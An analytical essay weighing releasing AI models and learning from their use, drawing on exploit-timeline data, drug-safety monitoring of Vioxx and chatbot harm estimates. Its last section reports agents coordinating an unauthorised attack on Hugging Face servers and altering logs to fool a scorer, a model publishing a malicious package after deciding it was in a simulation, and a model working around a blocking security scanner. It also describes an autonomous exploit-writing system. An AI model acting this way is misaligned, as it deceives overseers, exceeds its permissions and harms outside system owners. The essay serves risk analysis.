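If an AI provider does not block a request for help exploiting a known software flaw, the attack will still fail against an organisation that has already repaired that flaw. Security companies have recorded for years how quickly attackers exploit flaws and organisations repair them, so the data on both is far better than the data on AI misuse.

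### The life of a software flaw

First someone discovers the flaw, perhaps a researcher, a criminal or the software's maker. An honest finder tells the maker, which writes an update, called a patch, that removes the flaw. The maker usually discloses the flaw and releases the patch together. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the patch on its own machines. Attacks can start at any time after the discovery, even before the maker knows about the flaw.

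Releasing a patch also helps attackers. They can compare the program's code before and after the patch, find the flaw, and write an exploit, code that uses the flaw against anyone who has not updated. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch existed, and an n-day if the first attack came after the patch.

New attackers can start exploiting a zero-day after its patch comes out. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before patches arrived in late July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. Organisations that patched at once were in time to block the three later groups, though the earlier ones may already have broken in.

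### What time-to-exploit measures

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the release of a flaw's patch to the first known attack that uses the flaw. It is negative if the attack comes before the patch, so a first known attack on 3 March and a patch on 10 March give a time-to-exploit of −7 days. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, and are averages over flaws that attackers are known to have used.

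Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its annual report, gives an estimated average of −7 days for 2025. *The find-fix asymmetry*, a web page that compares attack and repair times, collects the earlier figures.

| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

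Some patches can arrive in time even when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. If attackers exploit seven flaws 13 days before the patches are released and three flaws a week after, the average is −7 days, but users still have a week to install the last three patches.

The average time-to-exploit can also be positive when most patches come after the first attack. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample were zero-days and 41 were n-days, but the average that year was still 5 days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days* puts the share of zero-days in preceding years at 61 to 62%. Zero-days were therefore already the majority when the average was about a month, well before it crossed zero. The average fell because the share of zero-days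 grew and attacks on n-days became faster, as Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* explains.

The latest figures are also the least certain. If attackers first use a 2025 flaw in 2027, the average for 2025 cannot yet include that long delay, so attacks in recent years look faster than they were. But investigators sometimes discover that attacks began earlier than anyone thought, which lowers the average. According to CPO Magazine, many first attacks also have no exact public date.

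The Zero Day Clock project starts counting from public disclosure of the flaw, according to IT Brief UK, so its figures are not directly comparable with Mandiant's. *The find-fix asymmetry* also cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers used 42% of exploited flaws before public disclosure. For the other 58%, the first known attack came on the day of disclosure or later, so at least some organisations had a chance to patch first.

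All these figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have attacked. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counts 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. If an organisation could predict which flaws attackers would use, it could leave most of the others for later.

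### How long victims take to patch and to notice

Installing patches is slow, and it has not become noticeably faster. *The find-fix asymmetry* reports figures from Edgescan, a security-testing company, on how long it takes to repair serious flaws in web applications. The yearly average has stayed between 48 and 76 days, and was about 55 days in 2025. This is an imperfect measure of patching speed, because some of the flaws are in an organisation's own code and it has to write the repair itself. But even if installing a supplier's patch took half as long, it would still take about four weeks.

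An organisation that cannot patch in time has to catch the intruder instead. The time from a break-in to its detection is called dwell time. Google Cloud gives a worldwide median dwell time of 16 days for 2022 and 10 days for 2023. The median then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 days in 2025.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the rise largely to more cases of espionage and of North Koreans who obtain IT jobs under false identities, each with a median of 122 days. The rise therefore does not show that defenders got worse. The share of organisations that found the first evidence themselves rose from 43% to 52%. Those organisations took about nine days, compared with 25 for organisations that heard from someone else.

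Nine days is still longer than the five to seven days that Mandiant's own testers, whom companies hire to attack them, need on average to reach their goals. In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, which might then encrypt the victim's files for ransom. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A security team that leaves minor alerts for hours will therefore miss its best chance to stop the second group.

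### How much of the change is due to AI

Most of the fall in time-to-exploit happened too early for AI to explain it. The average had already dropped from 63 days to 5 by 2023. Even for 2025, Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider breaches a direct result of AI and blames most of them on human and systemic failures. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days that year, within the 60 to 100 range it had seen over the previous five years.

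The evidence from 2026 is different, but most of it comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks, and Google also sells AI. Their counts are more reliable than their explanations for those counts.

#### Finding flaws

Public disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. Google's researchers concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Attributing the doubling to AI is partly an inference, since people might also have searched harder or reported more of what they found. The vulnerabilities AI finds are often serious. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of them allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker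 run commands on the victim's machine from elsewhere.

Google also found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Google's count is far lower than VulnCheck's 1,363, so the two companies must be counting differently. Only changes within one company's series mean much.

Google attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting known high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Yet *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports from the same analysis that zero-day exploits reached 22 in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, though one month could be an outlier. Earlier in 2026, Google had also found the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google's *Read our new report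 on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says this discovery may have prevented a wide-scale attack, which is hard to check because the attack did not happen.

#### Turning patches into attacks

The clearest evidence concerns n-days. In November 2026 Google described a system called exploit_agent, which it had found on an attacker's exposed server. According to Riley (2026), *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, whenever a patch for a popular web application comes out, the system compares the old and new code, identifies the likely flaw, writes an exploit and runs it, all without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not yet seen attackers use such a fully autonomous system.

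This was one system, and its operator had labelled it a pilot, so it does not show how common such attacks are. But other cases suggest that AI can work at this speed. In August, attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut's print-management software. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, probably also using AI to write their exploits. At one organisation, they gained administrator control of the network within minutes.

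AI attackers have weaknesses too. Markovic reports that defenders face many AI-written exploits that do not work, which waste their time but harm nobody directly. The automated tools also leave obvious traces that make them easier to catch, though Google expects them to become stealthier.

#### Writing fixes

There is less evidence about repairs. According to the security firm Qualys, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier. A large software maker can evidently produce patches in bulk, but the figure does not show how many of them AI wrote. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, thinks AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them, though this is his judgement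 and not a measurement.

Writing a patch is only part of the repair. Even if AI produced a perfect patch in a minute, a hospital that runs the software might still need weeks to find every affected machine, test the update and schedule the restarts.

### Why a rollback may change little

When GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI could end the harm by restoring the earlier version. If a model helps attackers exploit software, however, everyone who runs that software must patch it, and the model's developer cannot do this for them.

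Suppose organisations run 1,000 servers with the same flaw, and the patch comes out on day 0. They install it at a steady rate, so half the servers have it by day 20 and all have it by day 40. Attackers use an AI model to write an exploit and begin attacking on day 2. From then on, each server has a 1% chance per day of a break-in until it is patched or broken into.

On day 2, 950 servers are still unpatched, and attackers eventually break into about 160 of them. The table shows what happens if patching or attacks are faster or slower.

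| First attack | Half the servers patched by | Unpatched when attacks begin | Approximate break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 32 | Day 20 | 200 | 8 |
| **Day 2** | **Day 20** | **950** | **160** |
| Day 0 | Day 20 | 1,000 | 175 |
| Day −7 | Day 20 | 1,000 | 230 |
| Day 2 | Day 10 | 900 | 75 |
| Day 2 | Day 2 | 500 | 5 |

Attackers gain a great deal by cutting their delay from a month to two days, but very little by cutting it from two days to nothing. Once the delay is down to two days, how fast owners patch matters much more. Even when attacks start a week before the patch is released on day 0, only about 70 of the 230 break-ins happen before that day, and without the patch the total would keep rising toward 1,000.

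Attackers can also use AI to attack more servers at once. If the daily chance of a break-in were 5% instead of 1%, attackers would break into more than 500 of the servers, even if the first attack still came on day 2. Time-to-exploit would stay the same, because it measures only the time to the first attack.

Suppose the model's developer notices the misuse and withdraws the model on day 5, three days after the attacks began, which would be a fast response for most AI misuse cases. The attackers can keep using the exploit they already have without the model. About 27 break-ins have happened by day 5, and more than 130 are still to come. The response time is 38 days rather than three, because it runs until the last server is patched.

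A rollback can still prevent attackers from writing the next exploit if they have no good substitute for the model, but many will have one. The operator of exploit_agent had connected it to several leading models and to others that ran locally, so losing one would probably not have stopped it. For this kind of harm, a developer that plans to release a model and learn from its use should therefore estimate how long the owners of vulnerable software take to patch, as well as its own response time.

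### What defenders gain from AI

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. The Straits Times quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and now a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as calling AI a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. She said it lets companies find ten times as many flaws. Grantham-Philips and colleagues give two examples from late 2026. AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, and the security startup Calif used AI to help find one in Java, another widely used language. Oracle, which owns Java, released an update, and US authorities urged organisations to install it.

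A secret flaw also becomes less valuable to an attacker if someone else's AI may find it next week. IT Brief UK points out that this encourages attackers to use the flaws they know about sooner. Attacks may therefore increase in the short term, even if fewer flaws stay secret for years.

Defenders gain most if they get the new ability first. Anthropic initially held back its Mythos model because of what it could do, then gave limited access so that people could fix long-standing flaws, according to an article quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. In the example of the 1,000 servers, suppose early access lets the software's maker release the patch 30 days sooner, while the attacks still begin on the same date. The first attack then comes 32 days after the patch instead of 2, and break-ins fall from 160 to about 8.

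That calculation holds only if attackers cannot write the exploit without the new model. If they can work it out from the patch with a model they already have, they will attack two days after the patch comes out, however early that is, and early access loses most of its benefit. Exploit_agent and the PaperCut case suggest that attackers can already do this for some flaws. Early access therefore helps most with flaws that are hard to exploit even for someone who has seen the patch, and with software that updates itself quickly.

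### The cost of hurried patching

Organisations can respond faster by testing patches less before installing them, but an untested patch can itself cause an outage. The Straits Times also quotes Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, which sells automated attack testing, as saying that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches also change components on which everything else depends.

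After a series of outages in November 2026, many people suspected that hurried patching was the cause. The table combines the account by Grantham-Philips and colleagues with ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Known link to security patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had been deploying since the summer | Unclear, because Microsoft did not say what the fix was for |
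| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded an older system with data | None |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | None stated |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | None stated |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Some systems did not restart after maintenance | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence |

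Officials have publicly linked only the last outage to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the agency had been installing patches that followed the PHP alert in October, but the agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. A cable replacement caused the aviation outage, which stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Microsoft said AI and agents did not cause its outage. The government found no sign that the outages were connected or caused by an attack.

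Hurried patching may have contributed to other outages, but nobody has published enough evidence to tell. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained to ABC News that the public had received only "dribs and drabs" of information. His colleague Arun Sundararajan explained more generally that detection has improved dramatically while correction has not sped up to match. His explanation fits the repair times, whatever caused each outage.

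CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 showed how much damage an update can do when it goes to every customer at once. Testing a patch before installing it can prevent such damage, but it also gives attackers more time to break in. An organisation can estimate how many more break-ins the delay would allow. If the owners of the 1,000 servers spent two days testing the patch before installing it at the usual pace, break-ins would rise from 160 to about 175. That increase may be worth accepting to avoid a patch that could take down all 1,000 servers. For owners who would otherwise patch half their servers by day 2 and the rest by day 4, the same delay would raise break-ins from about 5 to 20. They could limit the increase by testing the patch on a few servers for an hour or two, then installing it first on the servers that attackers can reach from the internet.

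## What drug-safety monitoring shows about slow detection

Hospitals usually notice a faulty software patch within minutes, but they may take years to discover that a drug has a side effect, because patients fall ill one at a time and often with illnesses that people get anyway. Regulators have collected reports of such harms for about six decades, so medicine has a long record of how slow detection can be even when people are looking.

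Trials before approval miss some side effects because they cover few patients for a short time. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx, about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them suffered could still affect as many as one patient in 1,700.

### How regulators find side effects

Most monitoring starts with spontaneous reports, which patients, doctors and manufacturers send in after something goes wrong. The FDA has been handling about 6 million a year for all the products it regulates. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the agency launched a single system for these reports in March 2026 and now publishes them as they arrive instead of every quarter. But *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh,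 Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

Staff search the reports for safety signals. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* defines a signal as information that suggests a new link between a drug and a harm, or a new aspect of a known link, and that deserves investigation. The reports don't show how many people took each drug, so staff cannot calculate how often it harms them. They can, however, check whether one reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Suppose a database contains these (invented) numbers:

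| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 198,000 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds that a report about drug X concerns liver injury with the same odds for all other drugs:

reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (40 ÷ 960) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 198,000) ≈ 4.1

A ratio of 1 would mean liver injury makes up the same share of drug X's reports as of the rest. To see whether chance could explain the difference, staff calculate s = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), which is 0.163 here. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × s) gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 5.7. The whole interval lies above 1, so the result counts as a signal.

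This ratio does not mean that drug X makes liver injury four times as likely. If patients sent in another 3,000 reports of headaches after taking drug X, b would rise to 3,960 and the ratio would fall to 1, even though the danger to the liver had not changed.

False alarms are also a problem, because anyone with the public data can quickly run hundreds of comparisons. Of 1,000 comparisons with no real effect, about 50 will pass the usual 5% test by chance. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) looked for follow-up studies of 56 newly published signals and found that nobody had confirmed any of them.

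In active surveillance, analysts use health records or insurance claims to compare people who took a drug with people who did not, or with the same people at other times. This does not depend on anyone suspecting the drug. Congress ordered the FDA to build such a system in 2007, and *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* dates the launch of the resulting Sentinel Initiative to 2008. By 2016, Sentinel's database covered 178 million people.

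After finding a signal, FDA reviewers investigate further, sometimes with Sentinel's data. They can then change the drug's label, warn the public, restrict the drug's use or, in rare cases, remove it from the market, according to *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab*. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) follows 603 signals that the FDA reported from 2008 to 2019. The agency had resolved 413 of them by the end of 2021, and 78% of those led to action, nearly always a label change. In a smaller sample, published research had examined 57 signals and supported the FDA's action on only 17 of them. Either the FDA has evidence that it does not publish, or it often acts before anyone has confirmed the suspicion.

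### Years from approval to warning

katheride, in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, reproduces the abstract of the best-known study of these delays, by Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017). They followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 drugs (32%) later had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a label) or a public safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Only three drugs left the market for safety reasons.

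Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on limited evidence, from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 69% of them, after a median of 2.2 years. That is a higher share and a shorter delay than in Downing's study, but Mooghali and colleagues also counted ordinary label warnings. By Downing's definition the share would be at most 23%, so the two studies do not show that drugs have become more dangerous.

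The FDA required manufacturers to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies of 13 drugs, and 12 of those drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have required the analyses for drugs it already distrusted, but we would also expect this difference if people find more harm when they have to look for it.

Responses can be slow even after a harm is found. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found a median of six years between the first report of a reaction and the first country's withdrawal of the drug. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. Harms have been reported sooner after launch for newer drugs, but this did not lead to earlier withdrawals.

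### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) shows what can take up those years. The dates below come from Senator Grassley (2004), who chaired a hearing on the drug, and from testimony at that hearing by Kweder, a senior FDA official.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx |
| March 2000 | Merck completes VIGOR, a trial that compares Vioxx with the older painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 patients |
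| June 2000 | Merck gives the results to the FDA |
| February 2001 | An FDA advisory committee discusses them |
| April 2002 | The FDA adds the heart risk to the label |
| September 2004 | A trial against placebo also shows the risk, and Merck withdraws Vioxx worldwide |

In the VIGOR trial, 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. Either Vioxx increased the risk fivefold or naproxen reduced it by four-fifths, and Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. A placebo group could have settled the question, but it would have left patients with rheumatoid arthritis without pain relief.

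The response took five years and four months from approval. Merck had the first strong evidence after ten months, so it and the FDA spent about five-sixths of that time establishing the cause and deciding what to do. Remediation was quick once Merck decided to stop selling the drug.

Kweder defended the delay. Studies of ordinary patients had produced conflicting results and had to allow for smoking, blood pressure and other causes of heart disease, so she thought long placebo-controlled trials offered the best evidence. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, told the same hearing that the agency treated a drug as safe until someone was 95% certain that it was not. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, he objected that the same office that approved a drug decided whether to act against it. He said the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed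 the high dose.

Patients kept taking Vioxx while the FDA waited for a trial against placebo, which Kweder rightly said would give a clearer answer. Graham's study of patients at a Californian health insurer implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Using the risks from Merck's trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000. Even the lowest of these figures is large enough to justify acting on less than 95% certainty, at least against the high dose.

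#### Why a common illness is harder to link to a drug

Suppose a drug taken by a million people for a year raises the number who have liver failure from 10 to 110. A doctor who sees one of these patients has good reason to suspect the drug, which caused 100 of the 110 cases. Now suppose another drug raises the number of heart attacks among a million users from 5,000 to 7,500. It harms 25 times as many people, but two-thirds of the patients would have had their heart attacks anyway. Their doctors can easily blame age or smoking, and they can't tell from a single case whether the drug was responsible.

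Hardly anyone connected Vioxx with heart attacks until the link was in the news. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports and found no statistical signal until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug was withdrawn. Reports then rose sharply, but about 93% of the heart attacks in them had happened while the drug was still on sale. Anyone who judged the danger by the number of reports would have thought it was growing, when the withdrawal had just ended it.

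European health records already contained a signal of Vioxx's heart risk in the third quarter of 2000. Patadia and colleagues caution that access to such records can take another six to twelve months and that their method did not correct for other causes of heart disease. Moslemzadeh and colleagues partly corrected for other causes by comparing each British patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with that patient's earlier use. They could detect the risk with two years of data.

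Comparing harm with a baseline, the rate expected without the product, can reveal a problem even when nobody knows which patients took the drug. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) compared heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals with a baseline from 1997 and 1998. Admissions first rose clearly above the baseline in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale. They averaged 18.5% above it while Vioxx was available and returned to normal within a month or so of the drug's withdrawal. A related drug, celecoxib, had also come onto the market in 1999, so the rise alone could not have shown which drug was responsible, but it would have given the FDA a reason to find out.

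These researchers all knew what they were looking for. There is much less evidence that unexpected harms can be found this way. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* reports that only 2.9% of more than 2,400 drug-safety signals from 1986 to 2019 came from epidemiological data. Three recent Sentinel studies that searched for new signals found none, though the drugs may have had no unknown side effects.

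### The flattering update and people in distress

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was easier to detect, more like liver failure than a heart attack, because it was unusual, it began on a known date, and everyone who used ChatGPT could see it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI took about five days to respond.

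The update rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI missed the fault because it had no specific test for flattery before release, and its small trial measured mainly whether users liked the model. A Vioxx trial that measured only patients' pain would have missed the drug's heart risk in the same way.

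Harm to people who turn to chatbots in distress is more like a heart attack in someone taking a drug, because it could have happened anyway. People had suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and someone may confide in a chatbot because they are already in crisis. If that person later comes to harm, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot made things worse, made no difference or had been helping. The conversations are private and can run to thousands of messages. A user who finds the answers comforting is unlikely to complain, even if the answers are dangerous.

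In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had only recently seen how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It already had researchers studying emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the checks before release. That October, about three years after ChatGPT's launch, the company published an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by December, so that percentage would be about 1.3 million people a week. By then, families had already brought wrongful death lawsuits against chatbot companies.

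The rollback in April probably did little for these users. OpenAI could remove the obvious fault in days by restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, but that version already had the less obvious fault. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates from OpenAI's charts that, in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, GPT-4o gave what OpenAI considers an undesired answer roughly 60% of the time. It puts the rate at 20% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 8% after an update in October.

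### Setting incidents against use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to measure slow AI harms from incomplete public data. The number of incidents in a news-based database can rise because journalists report more of them, because more people use AI, or because each use has become more dangerous. Analysts therefore have to estimate total harm and exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) separately, then divide harm by exposure to see whether each use has become more dangerous. They call a problem "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling.

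The main example concerns how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when people in the United States sought support. The counts of reports below come from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching news reports | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times as many |
| Separate individual cases in those reports | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
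| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful answers per conversation | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

News reports increased almost tenfold while the estimated danger of each conversation nearly halved, much as reports about Vioxx rose sharply after the danger had passed. But more people received harmful answers from chatbots in 2025 than in 2024. If chatbots had answered as badly in 2025 as they did in 2024, 7.2 million people would have received harmful answers that year.

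The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues assume that users of every chatbot behave like ChatGPT's and get similar answers. They apply OpenAI's 0.15% to both years, so exposure rises only because the number of users grows. They also apply failure rates from especially difficult conversations to all conversations of this kind, which probably overstates the number of harmful answers. After allowing for some of the uncertainty, they put the probability of "mitigating" at 59% and "escalating" at about 10%. In the remaining cases, the trend was too unclear to classify.

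Yearly totals would also barely show a short episode like the flattery, which appeared in April and disappeared five days later. The study counts harmful answers rather than injuries. It doesn't estimate how many of these people would have harmed themselves without a chatbot, or how many a chatbot helped, so it gives the exposure without a baseline.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

In several ways, slow harms should be harder to find in AI than in medicine. Drugs have to pass trials that measure their effects on patients' health, but chatbots usually don't. A doctor prescribes a drug, records it and may see the patient again, but most chatbot users have nobody in that role. Providers also keep updating their models, while a drug's composition stays the same. In Merck's final trial, the extra risk from Vioxx appeared only after 18 months of treatment. At the rate OpenAI updated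 GPT-4o, a chatbot would have changed about seven times in that period. Researchers might still link a harm to chatbots in general, but they would struggle to identify the version responsible.

AI providers can log every conversation, whereas medical regulators have never had a record of every dose patients took, let alone of what happened as they took it. With these logs, a provider can count exposure directly, study the harmful answers and date a change to the hour. It can also give a random half of its users the new version while the rest keep the old one, and compare the two groups without depriving anyone of treatment. OpenAI already runs such comparisons before releasing an update. They would reveal more about slow harms if they ran longer and measured more than what users like.

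But the logs rarely show what happens after a conversation ends. A user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. Hospitals know more about outcomes but seldom record chatbot use. To study AI as Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied Vioxx, researchers would have to link each person's chatbot logs to their hospital records. These records contain some of the most private information people have, so linking them would require consent and strict limits on access. Until someone does this, providers can measure their models' behavior much better than its effects on people's lives.

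### What a slow harm needs before it can be left to monitoring

A developer should leave a slow harm to monitoring only if it has a measure of exposure, a baseline rate and someone whose job is to compare the two. With the first two, the developer can work out how small a change it could detect. Suppose it expects B harmful events in a period. Random variation will typically move the count by about √B, and a rise stands out if it is more than twice that. If x is the rise as a fraction of B, then xB has to be greater than 2√B, which means

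B > 4 ÷ x²

A 50% rise therefore stands out when the developer expects at least 16 events, a 10% rise when it expects at least 400, and a 1% rise when it expects at least 40,000. Large providers see enough conversations to detect fairly small changes. If a provider checks a million conversations a week and normally finds 1,500 with signs of suicidal thoughts, an increase of about 5% would stand out within a week.

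The provider would still have to find out why the number rose. A distressing news story or an influx of younger users could raise it, just as a worse model could, so the best baseline is a group of similar users who still have the old version that week. The provider also has to keep its counting method the same. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures for such rare conversations.

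Good data are of little use if nobody has to examine them. European records contained the Vioxx signal in 2000 but did not help anyone taking the drug. OpenAI was free to release the flattering update despite its expert testers' doubts, though it has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a launch. Laws now require some AI companies to monitor their products after release, but a company can also choose to assign this task, preferably to people who did not approve the release. They need the authority to order a correction, and a rule, written in advance, for how much evidence justifies one.

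The refund chatbot that wrongly turns away one shopper in fifty could meet all these conditions. The company can count the claims the chatbot refuses, knows how often its staff refused them before, and can have an employee compare the two rates every week. If the fault lasts a month, the company can still find the shoppers and pay them. Someone in a suicidal crisis, however, may have only hours, even if the total harm grows slowly. Monitoring can protect later users, but the developer has to test before each release how its model responds to people in crisis.

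## Whether releasing and learning is safe for agents and self-spreading failures

Agents can do harm without a person acting on what they write, and many agents may run the same model at once. This makes several of the conditions for releasing and learning much harder to meet.

### What changes when the system acts

Releasing and learning depends on having time to respond, and agents may act too quickly to allow it. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in August 2026, staff may need about an hour to learn of dangerous activity and pause it. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents took an average of 320 actions an hour against Hugging Face. OpenAI now wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do.

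Another condition for learning after release is that the early cases are tolerable, but there may be no early cases when many copies of an agent fail in the same way. Suppose a company's customers run 1,000 agents, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of deleting a database on any day. If the failures are independent, about one database disappears each day, and the company can withdraw the agent after the first. Now suppose instead that a garbled file from a shared supplier would make every agent delete a database, and that such a file has a one-in-1,000 chance of arriving on any day. The average loss is still one database a day, but nothing happens for nearly three years on average, and then all 1,000 databases disappear together.

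Agents can also draw one another into harmful behaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that investigators from METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board. One agent worked out how to get data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds were using its discovery. Another had doubts about running unauthorised code there but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". Some copies, however, called the attack unethical and refused to join.

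When agents reach systems that the developer does not control, correction may no longer be possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service. OpenAI could stop its agents, but the owners of those systems had to find and repair the damage.

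Finally, an agent may behave differently when it thinks someone is watching, so real use may not reveal the fault and lessons from tests may not carry over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to alter the logs of their own actions, because they expected an automatic scorer to check for cheating. This is evidence that agents hide cheating from a scorer, which is a lesser deception than behaving well for months in order to be released.

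Anthropic saw the opposite problem in the test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The model reasoned that publishing it would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An agent that believes it is being tested may therefore behave worse than it would in real use, so developers cannot assume that tests always make agents look safer than they are.

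Even investigators have trouble observing agents independently. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the METR and Redwood team had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files, and relied heavily on AI agents to do it. One of those agents had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team did not believe that agent had deceived them, but they could not confirm this.

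### OpenAI's case for learning from limited use

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI published an account containing its best evidence for deploying agents iteratively. The account describes limited, monitored internal use of a general-purpose model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a barrier in their sandbox, but this one often looked for a way round it. In one case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and deliberately worked around a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so controls that judged one action at a time could miss the model's goal.

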